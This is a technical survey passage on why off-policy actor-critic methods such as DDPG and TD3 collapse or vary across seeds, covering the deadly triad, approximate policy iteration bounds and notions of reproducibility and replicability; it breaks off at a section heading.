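# Instability and Irreproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning, and Conservative Policy Updates with Probabilistic Guarantees

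## How off-policy actor-critic agents learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In the simplest case, the agent keeps a table with an entry for every combination of situation and action. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks, which can handle tasks with too many situations and actions to list, such as controlling a robot, but learning becomes less reliable. An agent that controls a simulated robot well can lose the skill after a little more training, and two agents with identical settings but different random numbers can end up with very different abilities. One group of remedies, called conservative policy updates, changes the agent's behaviour only a little at a time, or only after the new behaviour has passed a statistical test. Some of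 these remedies carry a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

Much of the trouble, and much of the work on it, concerns off-policy actor-critic methods, in particular two algorithms named DDPG and TD3.

### States, actions and rewards

An agent might, for example, learn to control the Hopper, a flat one-legged figure in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that much of the field uses to test its algorithms. The Hopper has a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, joined by three hinges, and its task is to hop forward. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page gives the specification. The foundation maintains Gymnasium, the library that packages this task and others like it.

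Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time the agent receives a *state*, here 11 numbers for the height of the torso, the angles of the body parts and their velocities. It responds with an *action*: three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques at the three hinges. The simulator then pays out a *reward*,

$$r = 1 + \text{forward speed} - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2 .$$

The 1 is the reward for staying upright, the speed is in metres per second, and the last term is a small penalty for large torques. An *episode* is one attempt, which starts from an upright pose with a slight random disturbance. It ends when the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or after 1,000 steps (eight seconds).

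The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode. A Hopper that merely stands still for the full eight seconds has an undiscounted return of about 1,000. To reach 3,500 it has to average 2.5 metres per second without falling. Most algorithms, however, train on a discounted return,

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead (0.8 seconds, for the Hopper) counts for about 37% of an immediate one. So a Hopper that earns 3.5 per step has an undiscounted return of 3,500 but a discounted return of only about 350. Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, point out this mismatch: the theory maximises the discounted sum, while in practice researchers measure the undiscounted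 one.

A *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It can be deterministic, with one action per state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. The *value function* $v^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return from state $s$ onward if the agent follows $\pi$. The *action-value function* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, even if $\pi$ would choose differently, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. $Q^\pi$ is more useful for improving the policy because it allows actions in the same state to be compared. For example, if $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is higher for a slightly stronger push of the foot than for the push that $\pi$ prescribes, the stronger push is the better choice in that state.

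For a fixed deterministic policy, the action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s', \pi(s')) \,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The value of an action now is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of carrying on with $\pi$ from wherever it leads. The expectation runs only over the environment's response to $a$. It doesn't matter why the agent took $a$, so an agent can learn the values of one policy from data that other policies gathered. That is *off-policy learning*.

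### One training step of DDPG

An earlier algorithm, the deep Q-network, learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of each joystick move and picking the move with the highest value. This doesn't work well for continuous actions such as joint torques, because finding the best of infinitely many actions would need a separate optimisation at every step. Dividing each torque into a few levels helps little, because a seven-joint arm with three levels per joint already has 2,187 possible actions. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) solved this problem by adding a second network that outputs the action directly, and named the algorithm deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

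DDPG has a *critic* network $Q_\phi$ with weights $\phi$, which estimates action values, and an *actor* network $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, which represents the policy. It also keeps a copy of each network whose weights, $\phi^-$ and $\theta^-$, change more slowly. These copies are the *target networks*. The actor with its latest weights $\theta$ is called the *online policy*, and its copy with weights $\theta^-$ is called the *target policy*.

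At the start of each training step, the agent applies the action $a = \pi_\theta(s) + \text{noise}$. Without the noise, a deterministic actor would only try its current choice. The simulator returns a reward and a next state, and the agent stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in the *replay buffer*, which keeps the last million transitions.

The agent then draws a batch of 64 transitions from the buffer at random. The usual training methods for neural networks assume independent samples. Successive transitions within a single hop are very similar, so random draws from a large buffer come closer to meeting that assumption. Replay also lets the agent use each transition many times. Older versions of the actor generated most of the batch, so the learning is off-policy.

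Next comes the critic. For each transition $i$ in the batch of $N$, the agent computes a target from the Bellman equation and moves the critic's weights to reduce the squared error:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{\phi^-}\big(s'_i, \pi_{\theta^-}(s'_i)\big), \qquad L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(Q_\phi(s_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2 .$$

Only $r_i$ in this target is measured. The rest is the target critic's estimate, and using an estimate in this way is called *bootstrapping*. If the Hopper has fallen, there is no future reward to estimate, so the target should be $r_i$ alone. If the episode ended only because it reached the 1,000-step limit, the target should still include the estimate, because the robot could have kept hopping. Code that confuses these cases makes the critic biased, and *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists this error among the reasons a related algorithm did badly in large simulations.

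The actor moves uphill on the critic. With $J$ for the expected discounted return, the update follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_a Q_\phi(s_i,a)\Big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s_i)} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s_i).$$

The first factor is how much the estimated value changes for a small change in each torque, and the second is how much the torques change for a small change in each weight. The formula contains no reward, so the actor depends entirely on the critic. If the critic overestimates the value of an action, the actor will move towards that action.

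Last, both target networks move a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the online ones, a procedure known as *Polyak averaging*:

$$\phi^- \leftarrow \tau\phi + (1-\tau)\phi^-, \qquad \theta^- \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta^- .$$

Lillicrap and colleagues set $\tau = 0.001$. At that rate, a target network takes about 700 steps to close half the gap to a fixed online network.

DDPG hardly works without the slow copies. If the critic supplied its own targets, every update would also shift the target, and errors could compound. Lillicrap and colleagues needed slow copies of both networks to train the critic consistently without divergence, and accepted that this slows learning somewhat. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) examined this more closely on the Hopper. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates settled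 down even when the target critic copied the online one at every step. When the actor was also learning from the critic, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge. The divergence therefore seems to come more from combining the two updates than from the critic alone.

In DDPG and the algorithms built on it, the critic estimates the value of the target policy, and the actor searches for a better one. Tessler and colleagues liken this to policy iteration, the classical method of alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it.

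DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks with the same settings, but its results varied between runs. On a scale where random actions score 0 and a planner with full knowledge of the physics scores 1, five Hopper runs averaged 0.68 and the best reached 0.94.

### What TD3 changed

Fujimoto and colleagues traced much of DDPG's trouble to critics that overestimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 100, and the critic's estimate of each is off by 10, up or down with equal chance. The higher estimate will average 105. An actor trained to maximize the critic's estimates keeps making this kind of selection, and bootstrapping then copies the inflated values into the targets for earlier states. To check this in practice, they compared DDPG's estimates on Hopper and Walker2d, a similar task with two legs, with the discounted returns the policy earned, and found that the estimates were clearly too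 high.

Their algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), makes three changes. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target, which limits overestimation. The estimate may now be too low, but that does less harm, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread the error. TD3 also updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critic time to reduce its error before the actor relies on it. The third change addresses narrow, spurious peaks in the critic, which a deterministic policy can exploit. TD3 adds a little clipped noise to the target policy's action, so that similar actions get similar values. The new target is

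$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_{\phi_i^-}\big(s', \pi_{\theta^-}(s') + \epsilon\big), \qquad \epsilon \sim \text{clip}\big(\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma), -c, c\big),$$

with $\sigma = 0.2$ and $c = 0.5$ in the original experiments.

How much each change helps depends heavily on the task. On Hopper, the full algorithm averaged an undiscounted return of 3,305 over the last ten evaluations of ten runs. The average fell to 1,837 without the minimum of two critics, to 2,407 without the delay and to 2,393 without the smoothing. On Ant, a four-legged robot, removing the minimum cut the score from 4,185 to 850. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the score barely changed without it, going from 9,533 to 9,793.

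Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates is not settled practice either. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) reports better results from averaging them, in networks that also normalise their internal activations.

### On-policy methods, SAC and current practice

On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy gathers. The best known is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which collects a batch of experience, updates the policy on it and throws the batch away. This wastes data, but PPO is stable and easy to tune.

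*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced SAC, which is off-policy like TD3 but trains a stochastic actor. SAC rewards the actor both for doing the task and for keeping its actions random.

People still use TD3 and SAC, though both are old by the standards of the field. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends PPO where new simulation data is easy to generate, and TD3 or SAC where interactions with the robot must be kept to a minimum. PPO has been the default for robots that train in simulation and then run on real hardware, and *Bridging the Gap* reports that off-policy methods long failed to match it when thousands of simulated robots run in parallel.

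That has been changing. *FastTD3* (2025) tentatively claims the first documented real-world use of a policy trained off-policy on a full-size humanoid robot. Seo and colleagues then used variants of TD3 and SAC to train humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card, much faster than PPO. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared a SAC variant with PPO and other methods on more than 60 tasks. It performed about as well as PPO on the simpler robots and clearly better on humanoids and dexterous hands. They still treat the build-up of critic errors through bootstrapping as the central obstacle. To address it, among other measures, they update only twice per 1,024 new transitions, whereas DDPG updates after every one, and they bound the size of the critic's weights, features and gradients.

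Recent papers also use the older algorithms as reference points. SAC had the highest aggregate score in the benchmark of *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), ahead of TD3 and the paper's own on-policy method. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 tasks, 11 of them from Gymnasium's MuJoCo collection, and found large differences between identically configured runs.

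### The MuJoCo tasks and their scores

Six MuJoCo tasks recur in research on conservative updates: Hopper and the five that the Farama Foundation documents in *Walker2D*, *Half Cheetah*, *Ant*, *Inverted Pendulum* and *Inverted Double Pendulum*. In the first four, the robot earns reward mainly for moving forward, and in the pendulum tasks for keeping poles upright. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps in all six. Most of the tasks have a reward threshold, a nominal score for counting the task as solved. EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)*, the documentation of a library that reimplements the tasks, lists the thresholds for HalfCheetah and the two pendulums. The last column gives the highest average undiscounted return that TD3 reached within a million steps in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments.

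| Task | What the agent controls | What ends an episode early | Threshold | TD3 (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 joint torques, one leg | a fall | 3,800 | 3,564 |
| Walker2d | 6 joint torques, two legs | a fall | none | 4,683 |
| HalfCheetah | 6 joint torques, a front and a back leg | nothing | 4,800 | 9,637 |
| Ant | 8 joint torques, four legs | torso too low or too high | 6,000 | 4,372 |
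| InvertedPendulum | force on a cart that carries a pole | pole tilts past 0.2 radians | 950 | 1,000 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | force on a cart that carries two linked poles | upper tip drops to 1 metre | 9,100 | 9,337 |

The thresholds are a rough guide at best, because TD3 doubled the one for HalfCheetah and fell well short of the one for Ant. The pendulum tasks are easier to judge because they have a maximum return. InvertedPendulum gives a reward of 1 per step, so its maximum is 1,000. InvertedDoublePendulum gives 10 per step minus penalties, one of which is the squared distance between the height of the upper tip and 2 metres. The poles reach only 1.2 metres, so even perfect balance loses 0.64 per step, and the maximum is about 9,360. For Hopper, Tessler and colleagues assume that a good TD3 policy attains roughly 3,500.

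Scores from different years also may not be directly comparable, because the tasks have changed between versions. For example, versions 2 to 4 of Walker2d gave the two feet different friction, and version 5 corrected this.

The robot models date from around 2012, and Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes them as unrealistic and reports that TD3 and SAC can now solve even the hardest tasks. The tasks are therefore a poor measure of what the newest algorithms can do, but they are still reasonable for studying instability. If an agent reaches 1,000 on InvertedPendulum and later drops to a fraction of that, the task's difficulty can't explain the drop.

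## What tabular methods guarantee and which assumptions neural networks break

For tasks small enough to fit in a table, theory rules out such drops. Each policy that policy iteration produces is at least as good as the previous one in every state. *Value iteration* updates only the value estimates and shrinks their largest error by a fixed factor at every pass. Both results hold for discounted returns and a finite number of states and actions.

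### Two short proofs

Value iteration starts from any table of values $v_0$ and recomputes every entry from the old ones:

$$v_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, v_k(s') \,\Big],$$

where $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. The optimal values $v^*$ are the one table that this sweep leaves unchanged. Suppose the entries of $v_k$ are off by at most $D$. For any one action, the bracket is then off by at most $\gamma D$, because the reward is exact and an average of errors can't exceed the largest of them. If several numbers each shift by at most $\gamma D$, so does their maximum. Hence

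$$\max_s |v_{k+1}(s) - v^*(s)| \;\le\; \gamma \max_s |v_k(s) - v^*(s)| .$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the worst error halves at least every 69 sweeps and falls to 1% of its starting size after about 460.

Policy iteration first computes $v^\pi$ and $Q^\pi$ exactly for the current policy $\pi$. It then builds a new policy $\pi'$ that takes, in every state, an action with the highest $Q^\pi(s,a)$. The old action was among the candidates, so $Q^\pi(s,\pi'(s)) \ge v^\pi(s)$ in every state. In other words, following $\pi'$ for one step and $\pi$ afterwards is at least as good as following $\pi$ throughout. The same argument applies in the next state, and the one after that:

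$$v^\pi(s) \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_0 + \gamma v^\pi(s_1)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 v^\pi(s_2)] \le \dots \to v^{\pi'}(s).$$

If no state improves, $v^\pi$ already equals $v^*$. Because the number of deterministic policies is finite, the algorithm reaches an optimal one in a finite number of iterations. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) restates this standard result. In practice the algorithm often takes surprisingly few iterations.

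Both algorithms need the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them and adjusts one table entry after each observed transition:

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha \big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a) \,\big].$$

It converges to the optimal action values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size $\alpha$ decays at a suitable rate. The usual conditions on the step size are $\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty$, so that the estimates can move any distance from their initial values, and $\sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$, so that the noise averages out.

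### How deep actor-critic training drops the premises

The proofs assume exact evaluation, an update in every state, and an exact best action in each state. The sampled version also needs decaying step sizes. Tessler and colleagues compare DDPG to policy iteration and the deep Q-network to value iteration, with the target network in place of the previous table. The resemblance is real, but DDPG and TD3 meet none of these assumptions.

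The proof assumes exact evaluation, but DDPG's actor updates after every critic step, so it never uses converged values. TD3's delay reduces the evaluation error only a little. Longer training might not eliminate it, because the network may be unable to represent $Q^\pi$. Suppose the old action is worth 100 and an alternative 99, but the critic estimates them at 98 and 101. The agent then switches to the worse action, and the first inequality in the proof fails. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that approximation errors can cause oscillation and divergence even with known transition probabilities or infinite data.

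Updating every state is infeasible. Splitting each of the Hopper's 11 state variables into ten levels gives 100 billion cells, while DDPG's replay buffer holds a million transitions. The critic has to generalise to states outside the buffer, so an update for one state changes the estimates for many others.

Tabular policy improvement chooses the best action in each state, whereas a neural network policy is updated with a small gradient step to increase the critic's estimate, averaged over a batch. The monotonicity proof would still hold if the new action were no worse than the old one in every state. But a step that raises the average estimate over 64 transitions can lower it for some of them, and it also changes the actions in states outside the batch. Tessler and colleagues stress that a small change in the weights may greatly change the network's output.

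Step sizes in deep reinforcement learning usually don't decay to zero, because the policy and the data keep changing and a critic whose step size had shrunk too early couldn't keep up. This leaves permanent noise in the critic's estimates. Even in a table with a fixed target distribution, a constant step size of 0.1 leaves an estimate fluctuating with a standard deviation about 23% of that of its targets, however long training lasts.

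### How three harmless ingredients diverge together

A two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows how approximate values can grow without limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses it to introduce the problem.

The first state always leads to the second. All rewards are zero, so both states have value 0. The critic estimates these values as $w$ and $2w$, where $w$ is its only weight, so it can represent both exactly, with $w = 0$.

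Now let the agent update only the first state, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. If $w = 1$, the estimate is 1 and the bootstrapped target is $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$. The update raises $w$ by $0.1 \times 0.98 = 0.098$. This also raises the estimate for the second state, and the target with it, so the gap is wider than before. In general

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(2\gamma w - w) = 1.098\, w .$$

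After 50 updates $w$ has grown about 107-fold, and the agent values two worthless states at 107 and 214.

The runaway needs all three of its ingredients:

- **Function approximation.** If each state had its own table entry, the first estimate would approach 0.99 times the second, and the second would stay where it was.
- **Bootstrapping.** If the target were the observed return, which is 0, each update would multiply $w$ by 0.9.
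- **Off-policy data.** Suppose the agent spends 100 steps on average in the second state before the episode ends. An update there lowers $w$ by about 0.8%. In on-policy learning there are about 100 of these for every update of the first state, and together they roughly halve $w$. If the agent updates the two states equally often, the 9.8% rise outweighs the 0.8% fall and $w$ still diverges.

Sutton and Barto's textbook calls this combination the *deadly triad*. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives another well-known case, in which the algorithm updates all states equally often although the policy visits some states more often than others.

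Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* covers the evaluation of a fixed policy with linear estimates, which are weighted sums of fixed features. It shows that learning converges with probability 1 if the agent samples states as often as the policy visits them and the step sizes decay. Learning converges because the next states then have the same distribution as the current ones. The estimates at the next states are therefore no larger in mean square than those at the current states, and discounting makes them smaller. In the two-state example with updates at the first state only, the next estimate is always twice the current one, and a discount of 0.99 is not enough to offset the doubling.

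Even when the weights converge, the value estimates may be poor. With one-step bootstrapping and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound allows an error up to 100 times the smallest error the features permit. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any sampling distribution other than the policy's own, some task and some set of features make the weights diverge. They also constructed a nonlinear approximator that diverges with on-policy data, but considered it somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could do the same.

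Because DDPG learns from replayed data, the convergence theorem doesn't cover it. Its slow target networks help but don't rule out divergence. In the two-state example, suppose the agent updates only the first state and freezes the target weight at $w^-$ until the online weight has fitted it. Then $w = 1.98\,w^-$, so $w$ nearly doubles at each target refresh. If the agent updates both states equally, $w$ still grows by a factor of about 1.18 per refresh. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise found that a target network only slows the divergence.

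### What happens in large networks

Van Hasselt and colleagues then looked for divergence in practice. They trained variants of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, no true value could exceed 100.

No run diverged without limit, but many estimates passed 100, which van Hasselt and colleagues call *soft divergence*. These estimates often rose above a million before returning to plausible values. The two-state example behaves similarly if the critic has a second trainable weight $u$ and estimates the values as $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. The estimates shoot up at first and then converge to zero. Extra flexibility can apparently let a network recover from divergence that would be permanent with one weight.

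How often soft divergence occurred depended on all the suspected causes:

| Change to the algorithm | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning, all settings | 61% |
| Correction for overestimation, no target network for the values | 33% |
| Correction for overestimation and a target network | about 10% |
| Plain Q-learning, bootstrapping after 1 reward or after 10 | 94% or 21% |
| Plain Q-learning, uniform replay or the strongest preference for high-error transitions | 52% or 77% |
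| Plain Q-learning, smaller or larger networks | 53% or 67% |

The last row shows that larger networks diverged more often, although Van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted that they would behave more like tabular methods and diverge less. The larger networks still played better. Runs with unrealistic value estimates mostly scored worse, but some with estimates around 1,000 did reasonably well, presumably because the ranking of the actions was still about right.

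This is good evidence that the deadly triad matters in deep learning but usually doesn't make training fail. It's less direct evidence about DDPG and TD3, because the Atari agents picked the best of a handful of actions, without a separate actor that could learn to exploit the critic's errors, and the runs were short.

### When such learning does converge

In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) prove that the expected squared size of the weights in Q-learning with linear estimates stays bounded without target networks, replay or any other change to the algorithm. The agent must gather its data with a particular exploration rule that mostly favours actions it currently rates highly, so the data can't be as lopsided as in the two-state example. Bounded weights can still be far from the right ones. For tabular Q-learning, the paper also proves that the estimates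 converge to the optimal action values.

*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives conditions under which target networks work. Roughly, repeated fitting to a frozen target has to converge by itself, whichever actions the maximum selects along the way. If it does, and the step size is in the right range, sufficiently rare or slow target updates lead to the exact solution that the features allow. The two-state example fails the convergence condition because each fit multiplies the weight by more than 1. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) reports another proven remedy, which combines a target network with truncation of the estimates, but still describes the behaviour of Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood.

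*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) splits the condition for stability into one part that off-policy data can violate and another that the curvature of a neural network can violate. It shows that layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, can control both when combined with a penalty on large weights, without a target network or replay buffer. The regularised network converged on Baird's example, where versions without this regularisation failed. The proof assumes decaying step sizes and weights confined to a bounded region, and the limit need not be an accurate value function. Even so, the result gives some theoretical support to the normalised networks that Seo and colleagues used for their humanoids.

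Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, study two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, with random noise added to the weights during training. If the target were fixed, noise and regularisation would pull the weights towards a unique solution at some rate $\rho\tau$, where $\tau$ is the noise level. But the target moves, and a constant $L_p$ measures how strongly this affects the fit. When $\rho\tau > L_p$, the weights converge exponentially fast, although the noise and regularisation bias the solution away from the true values. Settai and colleagues bound this bias and extend the result to a form of off-policy Q-learning.

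None of these results covers TD3 as people run it, with a deep critic, a constant step size and an actor network that changes as the critic learns.

### Overestimated values and the next policy

A policy can also collapse while the critic's values stay within a plausible range. What matters is where the errors are. If an agent switches from a policy $\pi$ to a policy $\pi'$, its value from a starting state $s_0$ changes by exactly

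$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi'}}\big[\, Q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s) \,\big]}{1-\gamma},$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is the share of time that the *new* policy spends in each state and action, with later steps counting for less. Sandhu and Parr (2026), in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, derive from this that the new policy is certain to be better only if its estimated advantage exceeds the critic's average error on the states that the new policy will visit. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an average error of 0.1 there can cancel an apparent gain of 10. The agent can't collect data from those states in advance, because the new policy doesn't exist yet. Limits on policy change are the usual answer, since a policy that changes little will mostly visit familiar states.

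The actor's tendency to favour overestimated actions makes the problem worse. When an agent has balanced a pendulum for a long time, its buffer fills with nearly upright poles, and less and less data constrains the critic's estimates for tilted ones. If the critic overrates a push that tilts the pole, the actor will learn that push. New failures will eventually correct the critic, but by then the actor has lost the good policy. The pendulum is only an illustration, but this is a plausible account of how a near-perfect policy can collapse.

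Sandhu and Parr observed a similar sequence when they trained PPO in a small grid world with four rooms, where 20% of moves go in a random direction. The critic overestimated the value of some rarely visited areas, and the policy there got worse. Later updates steered the agent away from those areas, so the critic received little of the data that would have corrected it, but random moves kept carrying the agent back. Performance collapsed around iteration 80, and PPO never settled on the optimal policy. A variant that kept its target policy fixed until the critic's estimates had stabilised reached it. PPO is on-policy, so this kind of failure doesn't require a replay buffer.

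### How much a critic's error can cost

The classical theory does have a version for inexact values, *approximate policy iteration*. Suppose every evaluation is accurate to within $\epsilon$ in every state and the improvement step is exact. Then, in the long run,

$$\max_s \big[ v^*(s) - v^{\pi_k}(s) \big] \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon .$$

*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) and *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) both give this constant, which goes back to a textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis.

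An error of $\epsilon$ in the next state's value shifts an action's estimate by up to $\gamma\epsilon$. The agent may overestimate one action and underestimate another, so it can pick an action that is $2\gamma\epsilon$ worse than the best. If it does this at every step, the loss adds up to $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is also the most that one iteration can worsen the policy. Further iterations can add to this loss, which gives the constant its second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

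With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the bound on the loss is 19,800. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100 and the bound rules nothing out. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the critic would have to be accurate to about 0.0005 in every state. If the sequence of policies converges, the bound improves to $2\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, but with $\epsilon = 1$ that is 198, which is still above the maximum possible loss.

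The first version of *Stabilizing Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Policy Gradients* (Tessler et al., 2019) gives a simpler bound, $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, which comes to 10,000 instead of 19,800. It defines $\epsilon$ as the error in the value estimates and cites Scherrer's *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014). But Scherrer assumes exact values and uses $\epsilon$ for the shortfall of the improvement step, meaning how much worse the chosen actions are than the best ones. A value error of $\epsilon$ can cause a shortfall of $2\gamma\epsilon$, and substituting that into the simpler formula gives back the classical constant. The mistake makes no practical difference, since both bounds are too loose to be informative at realistic errors.

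Scherrer also measures the shortfall as an average over a training distribution and multiplies the bound by a *concentrability coefficient*, which the simpler formula leaves out. The coefficient reflects how much more often some sequence of policies could visit a state than that state appears in the training data. It can be infinite if policies can reach states that the data never covers. DDPG and TD3 face both kinds of error because their critics are inexact and their actors don't find the best action.

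*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that such bounds are often conservative in experiments, with most of the improvement arriving in the first few iterations. The worst-case bound can't be improved, however. Scherrer and Lesner describe a chain of states in which the agent can either move one state down without penalty, which is always the right choice, or stay and incur a penalty. Errors of size $\epsilon$ in just two states per iteration can make staying look equally good in one state, and an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way stays there and incurs the penalty at every step from then on. Far along the chain, at $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty approaches $198\epsilon$ per step and the total loss $19{,}800\epsilon$. If the penalties can't exceed 1 per step, errors of about 0.005 are enough to lose nearly the full range of 100. The errors have to fall in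 exactly the wrong places, and nothing suggests that a typical critic's errors do, but the theory can't rule it out.

### Are deep methods "strictly inferior"?

Tessler and colleagues call practical deep methods "strictly inferior" to their tabular counterparts, because the tabular ones ensure convergence and stability. This is correct about guarantees but goes too far as a comparison of methods, because tabular methods can't handle these tasks.

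A table of action values for the Hopper, with ten levels for each of its 11 state variables and three torques, would have $10^{14}$ entries and take up 400 terabytes at four bytes per entry. A million steps of experience would reach at most one entry in 100 million, and the convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to visit every entry repeatedly. The grid would also only approximate the task, because two states in the same cell can call for different torques, and the next cell depends on where in the current cell the robot is. The proofs would then apply only to the simplified task. TD3 has no such guarantee, but it learned to hop well within a million steps.

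A method without a convergence proof can still work in practice. The Atari agents of van Hasselt and colleagues combined all three ingredients of the deadly triad, and none of them diverged without limit. A method that provably converges can also learn very slowly. The comparison with tabular methods therefore supports only the conclusion that exact policy iteration can't replace a good policy with a worse one, while nothing in the design of DDPG or TD3 prevents this. Experiments are needed to measure how often it happens and how far performance then falls.

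## Stability within a run and reproducibility across runs

Researchers use the word "instability" both for collapses within a run and for large differences between runs. An algorithm can have either problem without the other, so the experiments have to measure them separately.

### Four notions to keep apart

A training run is *stable* if performance doesn't fall sharply as training continues, and a configuration is *reproducible* if agents trained with different random seeds reach similar returns.

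Suppose an algorithm trains the Hopper three times, and the three policies eventually stop changing, with returns of 500, 2,000 and 3,500. Each run is stable, but the algorithm isn't reproducible. Now suppose instead that all three runs climb to 3,500, but each drops to 500 for a while at some point before ending training back at 3,500. The final returns are the same, but no run was stable.

A conservative update rule that rejects every harmful change to the policy will prevent collapses, but it may also leave a run stuck at 500, as in the first case. Tessler and colleagues consider reproducibility across runs important, but they aim only for stability within each run.

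A third notion is *similar behaviour* across runs, which equal returns don't guarantee. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) trained three agents to make a simulated cheetah run, using the same algorithm and settings. One started with a small hop, another with a walk, and the third with a medium hop followed by a larger jump. This is a problem for anyone who adjusts the reward function and retrains, because a new gait may come from the new seed rather than the new reward.

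The fourth notion, *replicability*, is a formal one and requires identical output. Let $A(S; r)$ be the output of an algorithm that receives the data $S$ and uses the random numbers $r$ for its own choices. The algorithm is $\rho$-replicable if

$$\Pr_{S,\,S',\,r}\big[A(S;r) \neq A(S';r)\big] \le \rho$$

for two independent samples $S$ and $S'$ from any one distribution. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes $r$ as a random seed that the two executions share. This is the reverse of the usual experiment, in which researchers change the seed to see how much the results vary.

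The shared seed makes identical output feasible. Suppose two runs estimate the same value as 50.2 and 50.3. If both round to a grid with spacing 2, and the shared seed sets the grid's position at random, they get the same number unless a rounding boundary falls between the two estimates, which happens with probability 0.1/2, or 5%. Rounding introduces an error of up to 1.

*Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2023) gave the first formal results of this kind for control problems, with replicable versions of value iteration and of R-max, an exploration algorithm. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the idea to linear estimates and argues that identical policies, not just similar rewards, are crucial for predictable behaviour. According to Hussing and colleagues, the theory still mostly covers tables and linear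 estimates, and the one method for neural networks that it inspired has been tested in only two environments with discrete actions. None of this work covers DDPG or TD3.

An algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs the same useless policy is trivially stable, reproducible, consistent in behaviour and replicable, so the measures below are informative only alongside the policy's return.

### Measuring falls within a run

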